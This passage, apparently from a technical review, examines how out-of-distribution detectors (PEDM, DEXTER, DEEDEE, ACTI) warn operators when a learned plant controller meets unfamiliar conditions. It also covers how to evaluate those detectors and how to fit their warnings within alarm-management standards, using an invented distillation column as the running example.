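Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, treat OOD conditions as severe disturbances of the system the controller learned on. Their method, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), takes the action as an input as well as the state. Several networks each predict a distribution over the next state, and the program draws samples from each. In the form that *OOD-RL-Bench* gives, the score is the squared error of the best sample:

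z = min ‖s′ − ŝ‖²,

where s′ is the state the system reached and ŝ runs over all the samples. Taking the minimum is a cautious choice, because the score is high only when no sample came close.

That caution can make the score miss unfamiliar conditions. In the earlier ensemble example, five networks forecast bottom temperatures of 118, 120, 123, 121 and 118 °C. If the column then reaches 121 °C, one network was exactly right and the score can be zero, even though the spread alone should have worried the operator. A single network is less likely to match many measurements at once, so this problem should shrink as the state includes more of them. Still, a display that uses this score should also show the spread.

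*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) reports that PEDM beat the recurrent predictor on almost all of Haider and colleagues' own tests of changed dynamics, and tied with it on Danesh and Fern's sensor faults. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learns a model of plausible next states and flags unlikely transitions. It uses conformal prediction to set the threshold from errors on held-back normal data. The method's guarantee depends on new normal data resembling the old, so gradual fouling would undermine it.

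### Noise that persists

Nasvytis and colleagues divide anomalies into sensory and semantic ones. A sensory anomaly, such as a drifting thermometer, changes the readings but not the system's behaviour. A semantic anomaly, such as fouling, changes how the system responds to actions. The column at 60 t/h is neither, because its meters are correct and it responds as before.

They argue that earlier tests were too easy, because the injected noise was independent from one step to the next. Dust on a camera lens causes the same error over and over. They therefore generated noise with

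Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where εₜ is fresh random noise and φ sets how much of the last error carries over. With φ = 0.95, which they use in their illustrations, an error takes about 14 steps to fade by half. The controllers learned with independent noise. During each test run, the noise became correlated without becoming any larger.

One-step forecasts are a poor way to detect sensor errors that persist from one reading to the next. Suppose the column's true temperature is steady, the thermometer's error has a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, and the model forecasts that the next reading will equal the last. If the errors are independent, the residual has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.3, or 0.42 °C. With φ = 0.95 and the same overall error, it drops to √0.1 × 0.3, or 0.09 °C. The forecasts look more accurate even though the readings now stay wrong in the same direction for many minutes, so a monitor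 that flags only large residuals would miss the problem.

PEDM did little better than guessing, which would give an AUC of 0.5. Its average AUC was 0.51 on pure noise series, 0.59 when the correlated noise affected the readings and 0.57 when it affected the state itself. It did well in one setting, a simulated robot arm with one type of correlated sensor noise, where it averaged 0.84.

Their alternative, DEXTER, doesn't forecast. It takes the last ten readings of each measurement and calculates hundreds of statistics from them, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive readings. An isolation forest then scores how unusual these statistics are. It repeatedly splits the training examples at random values, and treats a point as unusual if only a few splits are needed to separate it from the rest. DEXTER averages the scores across all the measurements.

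On the pure noise series, DEXTER reached AUCs of 0.89 and 0.83, and it had the best AUC in 28 of the 30 other tests with correlated noise. But it scored only 0.51 to 0.56 when one type of correlated noise disturbed the robot arm's state. DEXTER+C, which adds a CUSUM, raised a warning on the pure noise series after 20 to 28 steps. PEDM with a similar CUSUM raised none before the runs ended at 200 steps.

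The ranking reversed for large, sudden changes. On the pole-balancing task, PEDM scored 0.90 to 1.00 on severe changes to the actions or physics and raised a warning within three steps, while DEXTER scored 0.55 to 0.71 and took 50 steps or more. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two, which makes sense because a forecast can expose a sudden fault at once, while exposing a persistent one takes a window of readings.

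DEXTER+C would need changes before it could run in a plant. Its CUSUM subtracts the average normal score but has no allowance k, so the total behaves like a random walk that cannot go below zero and will cross any fixed limit if the plant runs long enough. This matters more in a column that operates for months than in a 200-step run. The printed procedure also sets the limit using totals that can fall below zero, but keeps the total from doing so during monitoring. The monitored total is therefore never lower than the one used to set the limit, and false warnings would exceed the 1% target.

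### The same job with two statistics

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replace DEXTER's 794 statistics per measurement with two. One is the average of the last ten readings. The other is a similarity,

s · exp(−d/σ²),

where d adds up the squared differences between the latest reading and the nine before it, and s and σ are settings. Isolation forests score the two numbers as before.

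Training DEEDEE took about two seconds on 45 simulated runs, compared with four minutes for PEDM and 20 for DEXTER. The team reports that DEEDEE used about 600 times less computation overall. Its average AUC was 0.86 with correlated sensor noise and 0.79 with correlated noise in the state, compared with 0.81 and 0.70 for DEXTER. The paper says that DEEDEE beat PEDM in all of these tests, but its figures include an exception on the robot arm with strong sensor noise, where DEEDEE scored 0.82 and PEDM 0.87. PEDM was also far better at detecting most of the severe changes to the arm, often scoring above 0.95 where DEEDEE scored around 0.7.

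Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why two statistics that don't measure correlation can detect correlated noise. The steady column suggests that they can because both change when the thermometer's errors go from independent to persistent. The average of d falls from 1.62 to about 0.36, because neighbouring readings become more alike, and the standard deviation of the ten-minute average rises from 0.09 to 0.28 °C.

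Neither DEXTER nor DEEDEE takes account of what the controller did, so a planned setpoint change could trigger either one. An engineer could reduce this problem by calculating the same statistics from the residuals instead of the raw readings, though neither paper tests this. Both methods also score each measurement separately, so they would miss a feed of 85 t/h with 23 t/h of steam, where each value is normal but the combination is unusual.

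### What changes in a slow plant

The simulated machines in these studies respond quickly and report every measurement at every step. Many plants do neither.

Dead time is the wait between an action and its first visible effect. If extra steam takes eight minutes to affect the column's temperature reading, the next eight one-minute residuals can't be used to check the forecast of that move's effect. The model also needs the last eight minutes of steam commands as inputs, or the effect of an old move will look like a fault. With a CUSUM that needs ten informative residuals, the warning would come about 18 minutes after the move. Longer forecasts don't avoid the wait, because the plant still has to respond before anyone can check them. The dead time may also change with the feed rate. If it does, the model forecasts a temperature rise a few minutes early or late, and each large move produces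 a burst of error.

Laboratory samples are slower still. If technicians measure the column's product purity every eight hours and report the result two hours later, collecting ten purity residuals takes more than three days. A monitor can use temperatures and flows in the meantime, but a fault that affects only purity will stay hidden between samples. The program must also match each result to the time the sample was taken.

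Unmeasured disturbances make residuals ambiguous. A feed with more of the heavy component might also need 20.5 t/h of steam and would produce the same residual as the fouled heater, though the controller may have handled such feeds many times in training. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) explain in *Can you trust your Agent?* that a controller can learn to cope with a hidden quantity that stays constant, but once it changes, the measurements no longer fully describe the state. They add that an unknown situation need not lead to a harmful decision, and that their detectors struggled to separate harmless cases from dangerous ones. A residual warning is therefore a reason to investigate, but it is not enough for the operator to decide whether to clean the heater or wait for the next batch of feed.

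Feedback control hides faults by correcting for them. In the fouled column, the temperature stayed at 120 °C because the controller added steam, so a detector that used only the temperature would miss the fouling. The residual remains only if the model takes the controller's steam flow as an input. If nobody acts on the residual and the fouling continues, the steam valve will eventually be fully open. The temperature will then start to fall, and the operator will take over a column with no spare heating.

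The same comparison can help detect a faulty meter. If the feed meter sticks while the real feed rises, the model forecasts a steady temperature, but the column cools. The residual shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the meter as the cause.

### Which signal catches which departure

The signals differ in which of the four kinds of departure they miss. The entries below follow from how the signals work and from the column examples, but nobody has confirmed them together on a plant.

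| Signal | New operating region | New combination of familiar values | Changed plant dynamics | Faulty sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage check by distance or learned boundary | Yes, unless a few old records lie nearby | Yes | Only if the readings become unusual | Only if the false reading conflicts with others |
| Density estimate | Yes | Yes | Only if the readings become unusual | Often, but frozen readings can look normal |
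| Ensemble disagreement | Usually, but the networks can agree on a wrong answer | Often, but weakly in gaps between records | No, if the readings look ordinary | No, if the readings look ordinary |
| Prediction residual | Only where the forecasts become wrong | Only where the forecasts become wrong | Yes, after the plant has had time to respond | Sudden faults often; slow drift needs long forecasts |
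| Statistics from a window of readings (DEXTER, DEEDEE) | Yes, if a single measurement looks unusual | No, because they score each measurement separately | Only if the pattern of readings changes | Often, including noise that becomes persistent |

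## How reliable are these warning signals?

An OOD warning can mislead the operator in two ways. The score may stay low when the plant moves outside the conditions covered by the training data, or it may rise as intended while the controller still works well. Most published tests measure only how well a score detects unfamiliar conditions. There is much less evidence on how well it predicts controller mistakes, which is mainly what an operator needs to know when deciding whether to take over.

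### Unfamiliar and wrong are different things

Conditions can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the controller can act well or badly in either. The invented distillation column gives an example of each combination:

| | Controller acts well | Controller acts badly |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | The feed is 100 t/h and the controller supplies 20 t/h of steam. | The records taught the controller that more reflux lowers purity, so it cuts the reflux whenever purity drops. |
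| Unfamiliar conditions | The feed falls to 60 t/h, the usual steam rule still holds, and the controller follows it. | The feed jumps to 140 t/h, the column floods, and the controller adds steam. |

A perfect OOD detector would give a needless warning at 60 t/h and no warning about the reflux. Such needless warnings can be common. In the reactor simulation described earlier, slightly more than half of the estimates that LADDR rejected in unseen scenarios were correct.

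Whether an unfamiliar condition causes trouble also depends on the controller. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) compares two learned controllers on a simulated reactor, using setpoints they were not trained on. An ordinary policy followed the new setpoints poorly, while a policy that continually retuned a PID controller followed them well and did better than a PID controller with fixed settings. An OOD check on the setpoint alone would give the same warning for both policies.

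Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, conclude that a safety monitor should look for errors instead. They define a network's scope as

D = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where f(x) is the network's output and Ω(x) is the right answer. A perfect monitor rejects every input outside this scope, whether or not it resembles the training data. The scope belongs to one particular network, so it changes when engineers retrain the controller.

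Researchers tested how much a perfect out-of-distribution detector would help, using two kinds of image classifier and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. The sets contained new kinds of object, pictures that had been brightened, blurred or pixelated, or pictures deliberately altered to fool a network. The researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a perfect detector. With new kinds of object, this detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's mistakes in most cases, because those mistakes were on familiar images. It missed more in the other sets, where it also rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly. The ranking of six real detectors also changed depending on whether the researchers scored them on detecting unfamiliar images or on detecting the classifier's mistakes.

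Guérin and colleagues also object that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. One classifier's accuracy was 93.7% on ordinary test images, then fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at successive brightness levels, with no obvious level at which the images became unfamiliar. Similarly, a heater that fouls slowly doesn't become a different heater on any particular day.

Later work on monitoring broadly agrees. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) calls OOD detection at best a rough proxy for model errors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) notes that methods tuned for OOD detection generally do worse at detecting failures.

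The best argument for keeping OOD scores is that monitoring errors directly requires the right answer, which plants rarely have. Image collections come with labels, but nobody records the correct steam flow for every minute, and a bad move may take an hour to show. An OOD score is available before the valve moves. It is also useful when the controller turns out to be right, because it shows the operator that no past experience supports the controller's action. A plant can therefore keep its OOD scores but judge them by how well they predict controller errors. This is close to what Guérin and colleagues recommend. They say that most OOD methods can detect errors without modification and that only the evaluation has to change.

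Another suggestion is to remove the network's known mistakes from the reference data. With a simple monitor that drew a box around the training examples, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of rejections that were real errors stayed at 68%. The gain is small, but doing the same for a plant controller takes little work, since engineers can leave out of the reference table any rows where they know the controller did badly.

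### What an AUC of 0.92 means for an operator

Papers usually summarise a detector by its AUC, the chance that an unfamiliar step gets a higher score than an ordinary one. Many write it as AUROC, for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of unfamiliar steps flagged against the share of ordinary steps flagged as the warning limit falls.

Suppose the column's feed normally averages 100 t/h with a standard deviation of 10 t/h, and a change upstream raises the average to 120 t/h with the same spread. Using the feed rate as the OOD score gives an AUC of 0.92. But to flag 95% of the minutes after the change, the engineer has to set the limit at 103.6 t/h, and 36% of minutes in normal operation exceed that. This 36% is the false-positive rate at 95% detection, and it often makes a detector look much worse than the AUC does.

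If the engineer accepts false warnings in only 0.1% of ordinary minutes, the limit rises to 130.9 t/h and flags 14% of the new minutes. That may still be enough to detect a lasting change, because the first warning would come after about seven minutes on average if successive readings were independent. The AUC does not measure this delay.

### Do the common methods answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to the scores themselves. Many detectors rely on a trained classifier's features (its internal description of the input) or its uncertainty about the label. A network trained to tell cats from dogs does not need to learn what distinguishes them from an airplane, so it may confidently label an airplane a dog.

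Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped so heavily with those for cats that a Mahalanobis distance between features had an AUC of only 0.537. Uncertainty about the label also did poorly, because classifiers are uncertain about familiar photographs that contain several objects but not about some unfamiliar images. Averaged over their tests on a large photograph collection, a limit that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. They call this a false-positive rate at 95%, the same name used for the column's figure, but theirs measures missed warnings and the column's measures false warnings.

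Their objection to ensembles is similar to Young's. Adding ordinary data makes the networks agree more closely, although the unfamiliar conditions still exist. In an experiment that estimated this kind of uncertainty for a single network, detection worsened as the training set grew.

They also argue that even a perfect density estimate falls short, because it measures how likely a state is under normal operation, not how likely the state is to come from outside it. If the column's feed normally follows a bell curve around 100 t/h, the correct density gives a score that depends only on the distance from 100. When the average moves to 120 t/h, this score has an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.92 for the feed reading itself. The reading does better because, when it is used as the score, only high values count as suspicious. This helps only if the engineer knows in advance that the feed will rise.

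These results apply only partly to plants because they come from image and text classifiers, which can discard any detail that does not affect the label. A coverage check on feed and steam uses the measurements themselves, and a prediction residual compares a forecast with what happened. Disagreement within an ensemble of numerical models can also help indicate the size of errors. In the plasma study *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction*, the average error in predicted growth rate was 3.1 per second in the quarter of cases where the models disagreed least and 18.3 per second in the quarter where they disagreed most.

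Li and colleagues fault ensemble disagreement because it measures doubt about the answer, not whether the input is foreign. But if the operator's main concern is a bad answer, as Guérin and colleagues argue, doubt about the answer is closer to what the display should show. Ensemble disagreement still fails when the networks agree on a mistake, as the five policies did when they all added steam to a flooding column.

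Another remedy is to train a detector on examples of outliers. Li and colleagues trained a network on two familiar classes, keyboards and porcupines, and an outlier class of cups and skyscrapers. It then recognised bottles and cans as outliers but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. A plant's detector trained on simulated fouling and sticking valves would probably recognise similar faults, but it would offer little protection against a fault that nobody had thought to simulate.

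### What no detector can learn from normal data

Suppose the column's average feed might rise from its normal 100 t/h to 120 t/h or fall to 80 t/h. The best detector flags high feeds for the rise and low feeds for the fall, with an AUC of 0.92 in either case, but normal records can't be used to predict which change will come. A detector that flags feeds far from 100 t/h works equally well for both changes, but its AUC is only 0.86, and another ten years of normal records would not raise it to 0.92.

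Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved general results of this kind in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar data, can get as close as desired to the best possible detector for each kind of unfamiliar data under consideration. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), shows that this is impossible in the most general setting, where familiar and unfamiliar data may overlap. The 80 and 120 t/h cases overlap with normal operation, since a feed of 110 t/h could come from normal operation or the rise.

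Detection can be unlearnable even when in-distribution and out-of-distribution data never overlap. For ordinary fully connected networks and data without overlap, Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital instruments round every reading, so their possible inputs are technically finite, but there are far too many combinations for the result to help much. Fang and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

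*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) allows the amount of data needed to vary from case to case, and several of the negative results then become positive. Some cases remain unlearnable, again even without overlap.

The theorems rule out a guarantee that a detector will catch every possible change, but a detector with an AUC of 0.86 may still be useful. An engineer therefore has to decide which changes the indicator must detect, such as flooding or a stuck feed meter, and test it on those.

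### Fifteen detectors on six simulated tasks

The most careful comparison for learned controllers so far is probably by Mittag and colleagues, who tested 15 detectors on six simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft, swinging up a two-part arm, moving three kinds of walking or running robot, and playing the video game Breakout. They trained ten controllers separately for each task so that the results would not depend on any single controller.

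Their own detector, ACTI, starts from an idea in physics about running events backwards. One network learns to predict the next state s′ from the present state s and action a. Another learns to work out s from s′ and a. The detector compares how well the two explain what happened:

i = log q_f(s′ | s, a) − log q_r(s | s′, a),

where q_f and q_r are the probability densities from the forward and backward networks. Some steps are hard to predict even in normal operation. Mittag and colleagues hoped that such steps would be hard in both directions, so that the difficulty would cancel. The program then measures how far i lies from its normal value at that point in a run, in standard deviations, and averages the last 20 results.

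The main comparison used four changes, each at five strengths: noise in the readings, readings that drop to zero, a sudden shift in the readings, and a sticking actuator. The team chose the strengths by their effect on the simulated system before running any detector, so it could not pick strengths that favoured a particular method.

| Detector | AUC | False positives at 95% detection | Average delay (steps) |
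|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 13 |
| Forecast error of a single network | 0.911 | 24.0% | 12 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53 |
| CUSUM on the readings | 0.740 | 50.5% | 183 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.715 | 60.8% | 47 |

The delays apply to a different warning limit, which about 5% of normal steps exceed. At the limit where 95% of the changed steps are detected, even ACTI flags 12.8% of normal ones. In a plant with one step a minute, that would be almost eight minutes of false warnings per hour of normal operation.

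Mittag and colleagues could not show that the backward network helped. A version with only the forward network did not differ significantly in AUC, warned about two steps sooner and did better on another measure of accuracy. They recommend the forward-only version over their original idea, and say that without this control they would have credited the wrong part of the method.

Averaging seems to have helped most. At the middle strength, averaging over the last 20 steps instead of using only one raised ACTI's AUC from 0.929 to 0.969 but lengthened the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. Accounting for the action added only 0.010 to the AUC, though it shortened the delay by about six steps. A plant that already calculates prediction residuals might therefore benefit considerably from averaging them.

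An AUC of 0.958 is probably too optimistic for slow changes such as fouling. The main comparison excluded gradual drift in the physics because it met the selection rules in only three of the six tasks. On the lander, the AUC for such drift was 0.72 for ACTI and 0.73 for PEDM. For delayed readings, which resemble those from a slow instrument, ACTI reached about 0.68.

Three of the four main changes were also edits to finished recordings, so the controller never reacted to the false readings. In a real column, a controller that receives a false temperature changes the steam, and the disturbance spreads. The test counted a warning as correct if it came after the change began, whether or not the controller then did anything wrong, so it measured how well the warnings detected unfamiliar conditions, not how well they predicted errors.

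### Why the timing of the comparison matters

Suppose an engineer tests a detector on simulated start-ups of the column. The plant model forecasts well while the column is cold and less well once it boils, so the OOD score rises during every normal start-up. If the engineer introduces a fault halfway through, the scores will be higher after the fault than before it, but they would have risen without the fault too.

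Matched-time evaluation removes this error. The engineer runs each start-up twice in the simulator, with the same starting state and random disturbances, but introduces the fault in only one run. The engineer then compares the two runs' scores at minute 300. Both scores include the normal rise, so any difference comes from the fault.

To measure how large the error can be, Mittag and colleagues took runs with no fault, pretended that one had started a third of the way through, and compared the detectors' scores before and after that point. Eight of the 15 detectors, including PEDM and ACTI, separated the two periods, so they reported a fault that did not exist. Mittag and colleagues had earlier tested eight detectors on the lander alone, with nine kinds of change. One of these detectors, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, had an AUC of 0.90 with the usual comparison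 and 0.54, close to guessing, with matched times.

The choice of comparison can also exaggerate the benefit of a new idea. In a pilot study with one controller and no matching, taking account of the action appeared to raise the AUC by 0.09, but the gain was 0.010 with matched times and ten controllers per task. Any result based on comparing scores before and after a change within one run may be inflated in the same way.

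Conditions in a continuous plant change even without a fault. Outside temperature affects cooling, product grades change, and deposits build up between cleanings. If an engineer tests an indicator by introducing a fault at noon and comparing the afternoon's scores with the morning's, the scores may differ because the outside temperature changed, not because of the fault.

### Tests on plant simulators and real plants

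Most tests on plant data involve fault detection without a learned controller, and many use the Tennessee Eastman simulator. One commonly used version has 52 measured variables, 12 manipulated ones and 21 built-in disturbances. The simulated plant can run in several modes, and *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that a detector trained in one mode may not work in another. A good result in one mode is therefore weak evidence that the detector will work in a plant that often changes products.

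Detectors also score much worse on real equipment than on this simulator (see the section on density estimates). *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) adds that the ranking of the methods depends heavily on the measure and the scenario, so an engineer can't simply choose the method that scored best in a published comparison.

Blakely found that the ranking of detectors was somewhat more stable between the simulator and the real sodium facility, with about a fifth of the pairs changing order, although the detection rates did not carry over. Each detector's limit allowed false warnings in 0.1% of samples, or about three a day at one sample every 30 seconds, which is far closer to what a control room could accept than 12.8%. But the real recordings contained no start-ups or shutdowns, and the test period lay inside the training period, so the results don't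 show how well the detectors would work on data recorded after the training period.

Real data are becoming easier to find. *NoBOOM* (2025) presents the first collection of datasets for detecting anomalies in real chemical processes, including labelled data from a running process at the chemical company BASF and from laboratory and pilot plants. According to the paper, simulated data are generally not a sufficient replacement. The labels in these datasets mark process anomalies, but they don't show what a learned controller would have done or whether it would have been right.

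The nearest example with a learned controller comes from particle accelerators. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) describes a system that compresses beam measurements with a variational autoencoder and calculates a Mahalanobis distance from the compressed data. If the distance marks the beam as unfamiliar, the system switches from the learned controller to a slower one that needs no model. The method recognised beams that had changed because the magnets had moved. This was a single scenario, and an accelerator is very different from a plant.

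Nobody appears to have published the test that would matter most in a control room, which would run several OOD scores alongside a learned controller operating a chemical plant or a realistic simulation of one. Researchers would count how many of the controller's errors followed a warning, how many did not, and how many warnings came while the controller was working properly.

### How a plant could measure reliability itself

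A plant can make these counts for its own indicator. The safest way to start is to run the indicator for several months without showing it to the operators. If they could see it, they would take over after some warnings, and nobody would learn whether the controller would have failed. Interlocks and alarms stay unchanged, and operators can still step in as before.

Engineers should decide what counts as a controller error before they look at any scores. An error might be a move that pushes a variable outside its limits, or one that an experienced operator judges wrong on review. Times when operators switched the controller off are useful but imperfect evidence of errors. During the trial at Yokkaichi, some operators wanted to stop the AI because its moves surprised them, which does not prove the moves were bad.

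The engineers can then sort events into the four combinations. Suppose a trial produces 20 separate warnings, and a controller error follows five of them within an hour. Three more errors occur without a warning. The indicator caught five of the eight errors, and 15 of the 20 warnings came while the controller was working properly. Counting separate events is less misleading than counting minutes, because one long upset can produce hundreds of flagged minutes from a single correct warning.

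A silent trial gives a good estimate of the number of needless warnings but a poor estimate of the share of errors caught, because a decent controller seldom makes errors. If the trial contains three errors and the indicator warned before all of them, the true detection rate could still be as low as 37% at 95% confidence. To show a rate of at least 90%, the indicator would have to catch 29 errors out of 29, and a plant would remove a controller before it made that many serious errors in a few months.

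Engineers therefore need a simulator to produce the errors. They can run the controller on pairs of simulations that are identical until a fault begins in one, and record the OOD score and the controller's actions. For the column, the test conditions might include a feed of 140 t/h, slow fouling, a sticking steam valve and a stuck feed meter. They should also include harmless novelties, such as a feed of 60 t/h, and planned product changes. Otherwise the test can't show whether the indicator distinguishes unfamiliar conditions that matter from harmless ones.

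The controller has to be running when these warning signals are tested. *Model predictive control for laser thermal processing* (2026), a study of learned models for controlling a laser's heat, found that average forecast accuracy did not distinguish models that were safe for control from unsafe ones. The difference appeared only in tests with the controller running, examined separately for each operating regime. Replaying old records can test a coverage check or a density estimate, but it can't show how a controller would respond to its own mistakes.

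Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, describe an efficient way to find the conditions in which a controller fails. They tested learned policies on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and on a simulation of a paper mill, adding sensor noise, delays, drift and other disturbances. Each run gets a score that falls with the share of time outside limits, the severity of the worst cases and the time taken to recover. A score below 0.8 counts as failure. A Gaussian process estimates where the boundary between success and failure lies and picks the next run near it, favouring conditions that the plant is likely to meet. Finding the boundary took 152 runs, compared with 280 to 320 for other methods.

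Jang and colleagues use the results to decide before installation whether to deploy a policy. They found that 4.4% of the policies they approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. Their method doesn't produce a live warning, but the same runs would show where the controller fails, and engineers could calculate the OOD scores in each run to see whether the scores rise before the failures.

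Runs chosen near the boundary include difficult conditions far more often than normal operation does, so they can't be used directly to estimate how often the controller will fail. Jang and colleagues draw new scenarios for that estimate, 70% ordinary and 30% stressed. A plant would need its own mixture, based on how often it changes products, cleans equipment and loses instruments.

If engineers test the indicator on the same simulator they used to train the controller, the plant model's forecasts will be unrealistically good and false warnings unrealistically rare. They can instead vary uncertain quantities in the simulator, such as the flood point and the rate of fouling, and measure the false-warning rate in the silent trial. They have to repeat both tests when they install a new version of the controller, because a retrained network can fail in different conditions even if the plant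 and the indicator have not changed.

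## When does a warning become a nuisance alarm, and how is the threshold set?

An OOD score triggers a warning when it crosses a limit that engineers choose. A lower limit catches more unfamiliar conditions but interrupts the operator more often. Plants have faced the same trade-off with ordinary alarms for decades, and the rules they settled on also restrict how much a learned controller's warnings may add to the operator's workload.

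### What counts as an alarm

Two standards cover alarms in the process industries. ISA published ISA-18.2 in 2009 and updated it in 2016. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adapted it as IEC 62682, whose second edition is *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022).

Under both standards, an alarm is an audible or visible signal that tells the operator about an equipment malfunction, a process deviation or an abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". This last requirement excludes many messages that control systems present as alarms. exida's *When is an "alarm" not an alarm?* gives examples such as a message meant for a maintenance technician, one that calls for no urgent action, and a report that an automated step has finished. ISA-18.2 uses the word "alert" for an abnormal condition that needs assessment or action but doesn't meet the definition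 of an alarm. Many OOD advisories would be alerts.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response, and that the operator should have enough time to carry it out before the condition escalates. A warning that reads "unfamiliar conditions" fails this test because it doesn't tell the operator what to do. An instruction to switch the column to fallback control within ten minutes could pass.

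A nuisance alarm sounds excessively or unnecessarily, or fails to return to normal after the operator has responded, according to the IEC definitions in OPC Foundation's *E.2 Terms*. An OOD warning can therefore be correct and still be a nuisance. If low demand keeps the invented column at a feed of 60 t/h for a week and the controller controls it well, a warning that stays on all week is correct, but it gives the operator nothing to do after the first hour.

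### How many alarms an operator can handle

The usual benchmarks for alarm rates come from EEMUA 191, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association's guide, now in its fourth edition as *Alarm Systems* (2024). Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* gives its benchmarks as an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset.

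The steady alarm rate reflects how long an operator takes to respond. According to the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), an operator needs about ten minutes to evaluate the situation, correct it and see the process respond before the next alarm. The guidance defines an alarm flood as starting when there are more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ending when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The target is to be in flood less than 1% of the time.

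One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day for the whole console, and many plants already have at least that many before they install a learned controller. The Petromidia refinery in Romania had to cut its alarms by more than 95% to get within the EEMUA rates, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Emerson helps Romania's largest refinery reduce control system alarms by over 95%* (2026). The article promotes the supplier's software, but it gives an idea of how many needless alarms a large plant can accumulate.

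### The flood at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires hit the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales after staff had faced a barrage of alarms for five hours. The summary of the official investigation in HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* concludes that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also lists other failures: a control valve stayed shut while the control system indicated it was open, the screens gave no overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

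A residual monitor can detect this kind of valve fault, but it would probably have added one more warning to a list that was already too long for the operators to use. An upset pushes many measurements outside the training data at once, so OOD warnings are likely to sound during alarm floods, when operators have the least time to read them.

The Milford Haven accident had several causes, and the summary doesn't estimate how much the alarms contributed. Other accounts of alarm floods describe similar behaviour. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, warns that operators who face as few as ten alarms a minute in an emergency will soon abandon the alarm list and look for another way to solve the problem. OE Digital's *Cause for alarm* reports that several hundred alarms in the first ten minutes of an upset are quite common, and that operators then acknowledge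 them without looking.

A learned controller should raise only one warning per event, even if its monitor calculates five scores. Five separate alarms would use up half of the ten that EEMUA 191 allows in the first ten minutes.

### Why most warnings can be false

Suppose the column's monitor checks the OOD score every minute and wrongly flags 1% of normal minutes. There are 1,440 minutes in a day, so the operator gets 14.4 false warnings a day, which is already a tenth of the allowance for the whole console.

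Now suppose the column really does leave its training conditions twice a month, and the monitor detects 90% of these excursions. The share of warnings that are true is

share true = rD / (rD + F),

where r is the number of true excursions a month, D is the share detected and F is the number of false warnings a month.

| Setting | False warnings a month | True warnings a month | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
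| 1% of normal minutes flagged, 90% detection | 432 | 1.8 | 0.4% |
| One false warning a week, 80% detection | 4.3 | 1.6 | 27% |
| One false warning every 19 days, 80% detection | 1.6 | 1.6 | 50% |

In the first row, an operator would investigate about 240 false warnings for every true one. The second row has about 430 fewer false warnings a month, but one more missed excursion every five months. Most plants should accept that tradeoff, unless a single missed excursion could be disastrous and nothing else would catch it.

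The monitor has to give no warning in about 99.996% of normal minutes for half of its warnings to be true. The best detector in Mittag and colleagues' comparison fell far short of that rate when set to catch 95% of the changed steps.

"True" in this calculation means only that conditions were unfamiliar. If the controller handles half of those excursions well, the share of warnings in the second row that call for a takeover drops from 27% to about 14%.

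The first row also assumes that errors in different minutes are independent, so nearly every false minute starts a new warning. Real scores tend to stay high for a while. If each false excursion lasts ten minutes on average, false warnings that fill 1% of the day amount to only 1.4 separate warnings a day, or 43 a month, and the share of warnings that are true rises to 4%. The operator is interrupted a tenth as often, although the monitor is wrong for the same number of minutes. A false-warning rate per minute is therefore a poor guide to the operator's workload without a count of separate warnings on real plant records.

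### Which OOD signals should be alarms?

By these standards, most OOD signals should be advisories. A signal should become an alarm only when it points to a consequence that a prompt response could prevent.

| Signal | Treatment | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The plant model forecasts that a variable will soon cross a safe limit | Alarm | Take over or switch to fallback control |
| The OOD score is high and the controller is making unusually large moves or holding a valve fully open or shut | Alarm | Take over or switch to fallback control |
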